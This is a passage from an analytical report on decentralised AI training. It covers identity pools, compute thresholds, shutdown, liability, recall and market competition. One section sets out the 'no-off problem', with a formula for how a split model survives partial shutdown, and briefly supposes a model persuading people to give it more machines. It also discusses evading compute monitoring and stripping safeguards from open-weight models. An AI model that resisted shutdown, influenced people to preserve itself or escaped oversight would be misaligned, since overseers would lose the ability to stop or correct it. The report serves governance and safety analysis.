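Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had at some point held more than 100 accounts. All showed signs that the operator held the members' keys. Transfers of money between some of the pools suggested that the 31 had only 23 owners. Those 23 controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The true total may be higher, because the study did not trace 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

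The evidence that operators held members' keys is stronger than the evidence that they exploited people. Some members may have knowingly handed over their keys for a convenient service. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this was common, because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from customers who felt cheated. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, especially since members may not have known where to complain. But operators who controlled about 14% of accounts admitted to paying participants, and another operator sent images of children taking part. Ohlhaver's co-authors Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens, so they had little to gain from exaggerating its failure.

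The operators did not take over Idena's votes, because each pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained. Independent members used their majority to change the reward system in May 2022. The limit of one vote per pool protected the network by abandoning one person, one vote. A pool of 100 exploited workers had one vote, and so did a pool of 100 friends who had willingly shared a computer.

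### Could the same thing happen to World ID?

People have already sold World credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports of sellers on Chinese websites who obtained them from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an alleged price of $30. World's highest level of verification now compares a new selfie with the record from the Orb, which should make a one-time sale much less useful because the buyer's face won't match.

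Selfie checks do less to stop people renting out their accounts. Idena tested its members every few weeks, and operators paid them to come back. A broker could likewise pay people to take a selfie whenever a website asked. Each person has to be available at the right time, which raises the cost, but a valuable enough reward would cover it. World's move away from universal payments removes one reason to rent an account, but its new uses create others. For example, World has a tool that reserves concert tickets for verified people, and a ticket tout could pay a hundred of them to queue.

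### Do several issuers solve the problem?

With several issuers, no single one can shut a person out of everything. But how many people are shut out of a website depends heavily on how many credentials it demands. Suppose there are three issuers, each reaches 70% of the population, and having one credential doesn't affect the chance of having another. About 97% of people could then use a website that accepts any one of the credentials, but only about 34% could use one that requires all three.

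| Website's rule | People who can take part | Most votes one person can cast | Dishonest issuers needed to invent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular credential | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 3 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 78% | 1 | 2 |

Accepting any one credential includes almost everyone, but it again allows duplicate votes and makes the vote only as secure as the least careful issuer. Requiring two of the three credentials, and counting each credential only once, prevents duplicates because someone with all three has only one left after voting. Any rule that requires more than half of the available credentials also prevents them. But requiring two excludes more than a fifth of the population, and probably a larger share in practice, because people who lack one official document often lack others. It also restores the single identity that Buterin wants to avoid.

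Asking for two credentials therefore suits a system that pays out money better than it suits a discussion forum. IPTF, a privacy group within the Ethereum project, similarly proposes that each application choose its own combination of evidence. It notes that passports are costly for a service to handle because they bring legal obligations, while email addresses and personal vouching are cheap but easier to fake on a large scale.

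None of these rules stops people from renting out their credentials. A broker who pays someone to hand over a phone can use every credential on it. Renting also gets around Buterin's rising price, which increases only when one person acquires more identities. In the earlier example, one person would pay $10,000 for a hundred identities, but a broker who recruits a hundred people would pay $1 for each person's first identity, or $100 in total, plus wages.

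The main technical defence against a sale is to let the original owner return, cancel the old credential and get a new one. A buyer could then lose the account at any time. This could also help someone who had to give up a key under threat. It would not help a worker who is content with regular pay or does not know that the account exists. The defence also needs an issuer that can recognise the person and cancel credentials, so protecting people from brokers leaves that power with the issuer.

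## What would be lost in oversight and safety if these networks succeeded?

A government or company that can stop an AI model can use that power to contain a dangerous model or to cut off people it wants to exclude. Decentralised networks would make both harder. They have had little effect so far, because their models are years behind the frontier and every large training run has had an organiser. The loss of control would become serious if a network without an organiser came close to the frontier, or if companies stopped publishing weights and networks became the main source of models that nobody can recall.

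### Why regulators watch computing power

Training data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace, but large numbers of AI chips are not. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power easier to govern. It is detectable, because a large training run fills buildings with machines and uses a lot of electricity; excludable, because governments can deny a buyer the chips; and quantifiable, because developers can count the arithmetic operations. Toth and Oprisa mention a fourth, the small number of companies in the supply chain, and present decentralised training as a direct attack on this bottleneck.

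Under the EU's AI Act, which duties apply depends on the total computation used to train a model. The table lists the thresholds from the European Commission's *General FAQ* alongside the estimated sizes of the largest decentralised pre-training runs.

| Training FLOP | Main duties under the AI Act | Decentralised runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>23</sup> | Usually none of those below | INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B |
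| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | Copyright policy and a summary of the training data; technical documentation too, unless the model is open source | Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Also notification, risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity, even for open-source models | None |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation that would trigger the strictest duties. At recent growth rates, a successor would cross that threshold in 2027 or early 2028. The Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as the most advanced ones.

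These thresholds were already a rough tool before anyone trained large models over the internet. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and cannot independently check them. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a fierce debate among researchers about whether thresholds are useful, and attributes their survival to the lack of a viable alternative. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by a long-standing critic of thresholds, concedes that they suited the temporary task of getting four well-known American developers to talk to their government.

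Decentralised training also makes compliance harder, because somebody still has to add up the computation supplied by hundreds of owners, report it and carry out the duties that follow. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. A rule that works only through large data centres cannot cover any model small enough for strangers to train without one.

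Researchers disagree about how far hidden training could escape detection. Kryś and colleagues think the new methods increase the risk, while Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. An open network is much easier to find, because it has to advertise for participants. Any government could have followed Covenant-72B's progress while it was training, but it would have had trouble working out whom to order to stop.

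### The missing off-switch

Proposals for handling catastrophic AI risks often include keeping the option to shut a model down. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network may have no obvious person to hold responsible or place to intervene.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, gave this danger its name. A split model keeps running as long as the remaining machines hold all its parts. Suppose it has *S* stages with *R* copies of each, and authorities shut down a randomly chosen share *q* of the machines. A stage is lost only if all its copies are, so the chance that the whole model survives is roughly

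$$\left(1-q^{R}\right)^{S}.$$

With 20 stages and ten copies of each, the results are:

| Share of machines shut down | Chance that the model survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.02% |

The authorities would have to reach about four in five machines, across many countries, before replacements joined. The task could be easier in practice, because owners are not scattered at random. For example, one hosting company might happen to hold every copy of a stage.

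Money makes it harder to stop the model, because participants would have to give up their income just when the model was most valuable, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. Long adds that a model able to influence people might persuade them to contribute more machines. Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach, and that judgement carries some weight because Long's company, Pluralis Research, builds this kind of network.

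Better methods for checking strangers' work could make training runs harder to stop. If checks are only occasional, outsiders who fear a training run could spend heavily to spoil it with bad contributions. Long treats this as a possible emergency brake, but near-perfect checks that need little computation would remove it. It is a poor safeguard anyway, because it can stop training but not a finished model, and a malicious competitor could use it as easily as a worried government.

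No large network has reached this point. Two of Bittensor's three keyholders can pause its blockchain, and Pluralis can refuse to renew a machine's credentials. Centralised systems do not have a settled answer either. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

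### Who answers for a model trained by strangers?

The AI Act places the duties on a model's provider, normally whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. When a consortium develops a model, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Covenant AI and Pluralis would therefore be the likely providers of their own models. If a network had no coordinator, the only possible provider would be the consortium, which might have no office, no bank account and nobody authorised to respond to regulators.

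Some duties would be hard to apply even if the coordinator were willing to comply. Providers of the largest models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, but in a training run like Covenant-72B's, the participants own the infrastructure and each has a copy of the model.

Compensation for victims comes under a separate new product liability law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and an AI developer as its manufacturer. The law covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

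The directive exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and the software causes harm, the company is liable, not the volunteers. Many victims therefore have a company to sue, but someone harmed by a criminal who downloaded the model directly does not.

The directive is harder to apply to networks that pay their contributors. Covenant AI gave its model away, but participants earned tokens for training it. The directive can cover free products if the supplier has a commercial purpose, so a court might treat a free model that helps support a token's price as a commercial product. It would then have to decide whether the manufacturer was the organiser, the contributors or both.

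American courts have begun to consider who is responsible for networks that token holders govern, though not for AI models. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, describe three cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose token holders vote on how to run a blockchain service:

- A US regulator sued Ooki DAO over unregistered trading. Nobody appeared to defend it, and the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the removal of its website.
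- Investors sued bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, after a phishing attack on one of its developers cost them $1.7 million. The court found it plausible that every token holder was a partner in the business.
- An investor sued Lido DAO over losses on its token. The court rejected the argument that Lido was merely software and let the case continue against several venture capital firms that had allegedly taken an active part in managing it.

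Partners in a general partnership can be personally liable for its debts, so a small token holder could in theory owe far more than their tokens are worth. But the bZx and Lido rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, and the Ooki court never heard a defence. Because the courts looked at who took part in governance, cautious holders also have a reason not to vote, which could make the networks less democratic.

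Responsibility is already divided in the ordinary AI industry. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain of developers, cloud companies, businesses that adapt a model, and users, in which no single party controls everything. Most links in that chain are registered companies with assets and insurance. Someone harmed by a decentralised network's model might first have to identify anonymous account holders in a dozen countries.

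### Testing, correction and recall

The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. This works well for a private model on the provider's own servers, but badly for any open-weight model, whoever trained it, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

Companies have already created most of this problem by releasing open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that users can remove the safeguards from these models much more easily than from closed ones. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a user trains a model further on harmless data. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected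 version, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users don't have to install it.

Safety work on open-weight models therefore has to come before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing how much harm a model could do after someone retrains it for misuse. It also reports an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. That model was more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities later as models that had received safety training only at the end.

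An open network could struggle with both. The organiser can filter the text that Gauntlet assigns to participants, but a validator does not see how participants made their updates. A participant who added forbidden material might pass the validator's checks, especially if the update still improved the model's general predictions.

A company that trains a model privately can withhold it if it fails a safety test before release. Covenant-72B's participants, however, each held the full weights throughout training. If a final test had revealed a dangerous ability, Covenant AI could have declined to publish the model but could not have taken back the participants' copies.

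### How much risk would a network add?

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. That means comparing it with the open-weight models that companies publish, not with private models.

| | Company's open-weight model | Network's open-weight model | Network model nobody can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the training? | The company | The organiser, if there is one | The organiser, if there is one |
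| Who can hold back a model that fails its tests? | The company | Nobody, if participants have full copies | Whoever governs the network |
| Who can withdraw it later? | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever governs the network, if participants comply |
| Who can correct every copy? | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever governs the network, if participants comply |
| Which outsiders can examine the weights? | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |

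The first two columns differ only in what happens before release. Once the weights are public, the options for recalling or correcting the model are the same whether a company or a thousand strangers trained it.

A network that served large models from scattered machines could also remove an opportunity for authorities to intervene. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights does not by itself put a powerful model into mass use, because running one for many people takes expensive chips that are mostly in data centres, where authorities can act. Such a network is a distant prospect for the largest models, because splitting a model over the internet causes delays.

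Decentralised training currently adds very little risk, because someone looking for a model to misuse would pick one of the much stronger open-weight models that companies already publish. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could do most to spread dangerous abilities if companies stopped publishing weights.

They add that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind and defences also keep up. Both conditions matter because, as training gets cheaper, a network three years behind the leading models will still reach any fixed level of danger three years after they do. The delay helps only if hospitals, software companies and governments use it to prepare.

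Kryś and colleagues think export controls should remain mostly effective, because the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips without reducing how many they need. They suggest that controls could also take account of memory speed and the equipment that links chips within a node. Changes in chip-making may be a larger threat. Ansari warns that export controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last.

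### The safety case for decentralisation

The power to switch off dangerous models could also be used on harmless ones. Ansari wants more research into hardware controls but warns that leading companies could influence the rules to shut out competitors, officials could use a register of chip owners against opponents, and authoritarian governments could suppress independent research. Countries that own few chips would also have almost no say. Long sees a similar problem with regulation in general, because most users of a leading model live outside the country that regulates it and never chose its rules.

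On this view, a central switch is itself a permanent safety risk, because nobody can be sure who will control it in ten years. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government could use one. A society that ran its schools, hospitals and public services on a few private models would also be exposed to every mistake, outage or hidden bias in them. Having many independent operators would limit the damage from any one failure.

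Long's other safety argument is that a network would be easier to scrutinise because its training recipe would be public. Leading companies keep their data and methods secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that their models have behaviours that somebody planted or nobody noticed. Long also expects cooperation to ease the pressure on rival companies to release models before they are ready.

The argument about capture is the strongest of these, because it holds however well the networks perform. The argument about competition is weak unless a network replaces the leading companies, since otherwise the network just gives them one more rival to beat. Long goes too far in claiming that transparency removes all risk of hidden behaviour. Researchers can read every document a model was trained on and still not know what it will do, and in an open training run they cannot be sure that participants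 used only those documents.

No single network could offer both the fullest scrutiny and the best protection against misuse. Public weights let anyone study a model, but they also let anyone remove its safeguards. Long's preferred design, a model nobody can download, prevents both.

### Designs in between

One compromise is open participation with an accountable operator. Anyone who meets published conditions can contribute machines, but a named organisation accepts the legal duties of a provider, tests the model and can pause the run. Pluralis-8B came close to the technical part of this. For safety, the operator would also have to split the model so that participants did not already hold the weights it might decide to withhold. Supporters of decentralisation would object that a government can give the operator orders, as it did to Anthropic. Safety advocates would worry that a small start-up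 could not afford proper tests or pay for serious harm, and that it would lose control of the model once it published the weights.

Long proposes that the participants govern instead. Nobody could extract the model, and changes to it would need collective approval, so a single malicious user could not retrain it. But the people voting on whether to stop a profitable model would be earning money from it. Users who disliked the outcome could not keep a copy.

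A third possibility is to divide control of the switch. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours several partly independent centres of control that watch one another, and Ansari describes a proposal to require approval from most or all of a group of governments for certain training runs. Suppose five institutions hold keys to a pause button. Each has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse its key and, separately, a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

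| Keys needed to pause | Chance of misuse | Chance that a needed pause fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only key, with one holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree reduces both dangers more than tenfold, but only if the keyholders are independent. Bittensor's three keyholders all work for the same foundation, so their two-of-three rule offers much less protection than it would if they were independent. Supporters of decentralisation would ask who appoints the five, and expect powerful governments to choose them. Safety advocates would reply that three institutions in different countries may take days to agree when a response is needed within hours, and that a pause button stops only machines whose owners still run the software that responds to it.

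## Would these systems weaken the leading AI companies, and would other remedies do more?

A decentralised network could weaken the leading AI companies without matching their best models, because a customer who can go elsewhere is harder to overcharge or threaten. So far, most of this competitive pressure has come from companies that publish their models' weights, and decentralised networks also depend on those companies for models to run.

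### How a weaker model can limit a stronger one's price

In the theoretical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a firm that rejects its only AI provider's offer has to do without AI. A rival provider or an open-weight model improves the firm's outside option (its best alternative to the deal), so the first provider has to offer better terms to keep the firm as a customer.

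Suppose an insurer uses AI to process claims, and each claim the model handles correctly is worth $5. A leading closed model handles 95% correctly. An open model handles a smaller share and costs $0.30 per claim. If *v* is the value of a correct result, *q* is the share each model gets right and *p* is the price, the most the closed provider can charge before the insurer switches is

$$p_{\text{max}} = v\,(q_{\text{closed}} - q_{\text{open}}) + p_{\text{open}}.$$

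The last column of the table assumes that the insurer has been paying the closed provider $0.50 per claim.

| Claims the open model handles correctly | Highest price for the closed model | Insurer's loss per claim if the closed provider cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.55 | $0.05 |
| 70% | $1.55 | $1.05 |
| 50% | $2.55 | $2.05 |
| 6% or less | $4.75 | $4.25 |

At 6%, the open model costs the insurer as much as it earns, so using it is no better than using no AI. The closed provider can therefore charge the full $4.75 that its own model is worth.

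The same performance gap matters more when the work is more valuable. If a correct result were worth $500, the five-point gap in the first row would be worth $25, and the closed provider could charge up to $25.30. Switching costs also raise the limit. If the insurer had to spend $20,000 on new software to move 100,000 claims, the limit in the first row would rise by $0.20 per claim, from $0.55 to $0.75.

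A new network adds pressure only if it improves on the alternatives customers already have. If it trained a model that handled 60% of claims and charged $0.10, the insurer would gain $2.90 per claim. That is less than the $4.20 it could get from the 90% model, so the closed provider's price limit would stay at $0.55. A network that served the existing 90% model for $0.25 would lower the limit to $0.50. For now, serving other companies' models more cheaply is a more realistic way to influence prices than training a weaker one.

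A customer can also switch to another closed provider, but one government could restrict several of them at once, as happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Published weights protect better against that if the customer has already arranged somewhere to run them.

### Have open models held prices down?

The effect does not require many customers to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the price level for other Chinese AI services since early 2025, even for customers who never used DeepSeek.

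*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years and those for mid-range models about every 1.6 years. Flagship models showed no steady decline. This matches the insurance example if customers use flagships for their most valuable work. But better chips and software also made models cheaper to run, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the fall came from competition.

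The same paper measured market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. The total fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to a market going from two equal companies to five.

Customers were slow to adopt cheaper models. Research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, described by MIT Sloan, found that in 2025 open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance at 87% lower prices but handled only about 20% of the traffic on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that customers responded only weakly to price. They paid for closed models when the work was important and used open ones for large volumes of cheaper work.

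Since then, open models have gained a lot of ground. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion word pieces) | Four companies' closed models (trillion word pieces) | Four companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
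| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share while their own traffic nearly tripled in six months. They also earn much more from each request. At 2025's average prices of $1.86 per million word pieces for closed models and $0.23 for all others, the four companies' 23% of traffic would bring in about 71% of the revenue. OpenRouter is also designed to make switching easy, so its customers are unusually free to leave.

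Prices per word piece can exaggerate the saving. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, cost 70% less per word piece than Claude Fable 5. But Taboga notes that Kimi K3 wrote unusually long answers, so running a standard set of tests cost only 57% less.

### Who profits when a model is free?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published the best-known critique of openness as a remedy in *Nature* in 2024. They grant that open AI can let outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model, but argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, because developers still need data, workers, programming tools and computing power. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), described these resources as "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

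They also argue that big companies can profit from openness. Meta created PyTorch, a free set of tools for building AI models. When outside developers use PyTorch, Meta can easily adopt their improvements because its own systems already run on it. A free model can also increase demand for whatever people need to run it.

Developments since 2024 support this part of the critique. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model, because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue then grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. The five largest owners of AI computing power also increased their share of it while open models were spreading.

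The best open models are also too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or several such servers for a busy service. Moonshot, the model's developer, ran short of machines within days of the launch and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

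Taboga argues that customers buy a whole service, and the model's weights are only one part of it. The leading companies also offer guarantees of reliability, software that connects a model to a customer's files and tools, and somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong. They learn from the corrections of millions of customers, which a new rival cannot buy.

The market reaction to Kimi K3 suggests that a strong open model may hurt smaller competitors more than the leaders. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%, while contracts that tracked the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Taboga cautions that other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also moved prices that week, and that the contracts may have been thinly traded.

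Defenders of openness reply that it can spread power without making everyone equal. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* points to universities, small firms and civil-society groups that would otherwise depend on a few providers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Such a model can be useful without competing with Claude, because its users could not have rented an equivalent.

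The AI newsletter Interconnects makes the more ambitious economic argument that different companies will supply each part of an open system, with enough competition at every stage to keep prices low. This is plausible for hosting, because any company with suitable machines can offer the same model. It is much less plausible for advanced chips, which have few suppliers.

The critique is therefore convincing about the power to make leading models, which still depends on chips and money, but weaker about the power to cut off access and set terms. A small business that can move between ten hosts of the same model has more freedom than one with a single supplier, even if all ten hosts buy from Nvidia.

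### How the remedies compare

The table compares decentralised networks with four other remedies.

| Remedy | Power to make leading models | Power to cut off access | Power to set terms | Power to decide who can participate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' open-weight models | Adds developers, mostly Chinese | Greatly reduced once people have copies | Reduced, because rivals can host the same model | Anyone can use or adapt the model, but the company decides what to release next |
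| Public computing | Could add a few developers | Passes partly to governments | Public funders can require open results | Officials or expert panels choose projects |
| Competition and portability rules | Little direct effect | Can limit companies' refusals, but not governments' orders | Reduced if regulators enforce the rules | Can require large platforms to admit rivals |
| Organisations pooling data centres | Members can train larger models together | Members control their own machines | Members agree terms | Members decide whom to admit |
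| Decentralised networks | Little effect so far | Reduced for models with published weights | Some price competition | Often open, within rules that a few people can change |

### Open-weight models from companies

Open-weight models released by companies currently do the most to give customers an alternative. Raschka (2026) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

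Other measures are less favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that Kimi K3's test scores overstated its ability and guessed that it was about six months behind in July. By comparison, Covenant-72B was years behind when it appeared.

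Most of the leading open models come from China. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. These models reduce dependence on American companies, but some organisations cannot use them. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that several people's employers ruled out Chinese models for reasons of image or compliance.

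The developers of open models keep control of future releases. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv says that large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft publish weights mainly for publicity and to get people using their technology, and could change course within a week. Open models also earn little relative to their use. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that they accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue.

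China's supply of open models may also weaken. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American limits on renting chips to Chinese developers and better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's answers. It suggests that the gap with American companies could grow to nine months. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Taboga describes the claims as contested. If they are true, some of the best alternatives to closed models are good partly because they were trained on closed models' answers.

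Decentralised serving depends on these companies, although decentralised training projects compete with them. An independent operator that hosts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gives customers another place to get the model. According to Willison, Moonshot charges half as much for it as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. If Moonshot raised its price, other hosts could undercut it.

### Public computing

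Governments can also pay for computers and publish the models trained on them. A Swiss public consortium trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion word pieces. Its training took roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 13 times as much as Covenant-72B's.

The European Union plans much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. Under the European Commission's 2025 plan, each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, about 625 times as many as a full round of Covenant-72B. If the chips were B200s, though, a site would have only about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 in July 2026. Public agencies and private investors would share the cost, so control would depend on the terms of each partnership.

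The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time provided by government agencies and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. It helps universities do research they could not otherwise afford, but because it relies on those companies' contributions, it is a weak check on their power.

Public computing could help decentralised networks by supplying models for them to serve, and public research centres could join pooled training runs. It could also draw researchers away from the networks, since free time on one large machine is easier to use than time on hundreds of scattered ones. It offers less protection from governments than the networks do, because a ministry that pays for a data centre can favour certain projects or close the centre.

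### Competition and portability rules

Competition rules can act directly on companies that already have power. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. All three investors also rent out computing power. A regulator could forbid them from giving their partners better access to chips than competing developers get, or block an acquisition that would remove a rival.

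Portability rules make it cheaper for customers to leave a provider. In the insurance example, cutting the switching cost from $0.20 to $0.10 per claim would lower the closed provider's price limit from $0.75 to $0.65, even if no one trained a better model.

Europe already has some of these rules. Its data protection law lets people move personal data they have provided to a service, and its Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for it. But the right to move personal data does not cover conclusions a service has drawn about someone, such as the preferences an AI assistant has inferred over several years.

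*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that these details become more important as AI gets cheaper, because companies can then earn more from stored memory and software connections that are hard to replace. Shared technical standards help, but a company can follow a standard for connecting tools and still keep its own login and memory systems. Open identity could let a customer prove to a new provider that an exported history is theirs, though the customer would then depend on whoever issued the credential.

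This remedy depends on regulators and courts, which can take years to act. Their rules would help decentralised networks win customers, but would not supply them with chips or stop a government from ordering a model's withdrawal.

### Organisations that pool their own data centres

A group of universities, hospitals or medium-sized companies could use the same training methods as a decentralised network while admitting only members it knows. Contracts could replace tokens and much of the checking needed when participants are strangers.

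If 20 organisations each contributed 1,000 H100s, each would need equipment worth about $32 million at Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power. Running at 30% of their rated speed, the chips could do about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Training 20 separate copies of the model would be less efficient, reducing this to the equivalent of about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is more than 100 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, but only about a ninth of Grok 4's total.

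Private data could give such a group an advantage. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralised methods could train models on data that owners are unwilling to give to an AI company, such as vehicle records or private conversations. Several hospitals could train a shared model while each kept its patients' records on its own machines. This model might be more useful to them than a larger general one, although they would still have to check that it did not reveal information about individual patients.

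This remedy is mostly untried at that scale, and it would spread power only among organisations that can afford to join. It competes with open networks for well-equipped participants, because a hospital, for example, has good reasons to prefer partners it can sue. But each side could use the other's software, and decentralised operators could serve any model that a group published.

### If companies stopped publishing weights

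Decentralised operators could keep serving every model they had already downloaded, but those models would quickly fall behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If no better open model appeared, the gap would reach about 15 months by December 2027.

Models from pooled training could replace older open models sooner than current ones. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each word piece and was trained on 14.8 trillion of them, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, seven times as much as Covenant-72B's. At fivefold annual growth, decentralised runs would reach that size around the middle of 2027, when DeepSeek-V3 would be about two and a half years old.

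Memory could be a bigger obstacle than money to repeating that run. DeepSeek put the cost of training the base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, though outside analysts have questioned its cost claims. With the method used for Covenant-72B, every participant would have to hold a model nine times the size of Covenant-72B. In small-scale tests of BlockTrain, Toth and Oprisa cut one of the largest uses of memory about 500-fold by training only one part of the model on each machine.

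A network could instead use reinforcement learning to improve the last good model a company had published, but the results so far are not encouraging. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the Alibaba model it started from. They could not tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

The networks' chances would also depend on why companies had stopped releasing open models. If American chip controls had held back Chinese developers, participants outside China could still buy chips and might find more demand for their models. If companies had stopped because open models earned too little, the networks would face the same problem with less money. A law against publishing powerful models would probably apply to a network's organisers too.
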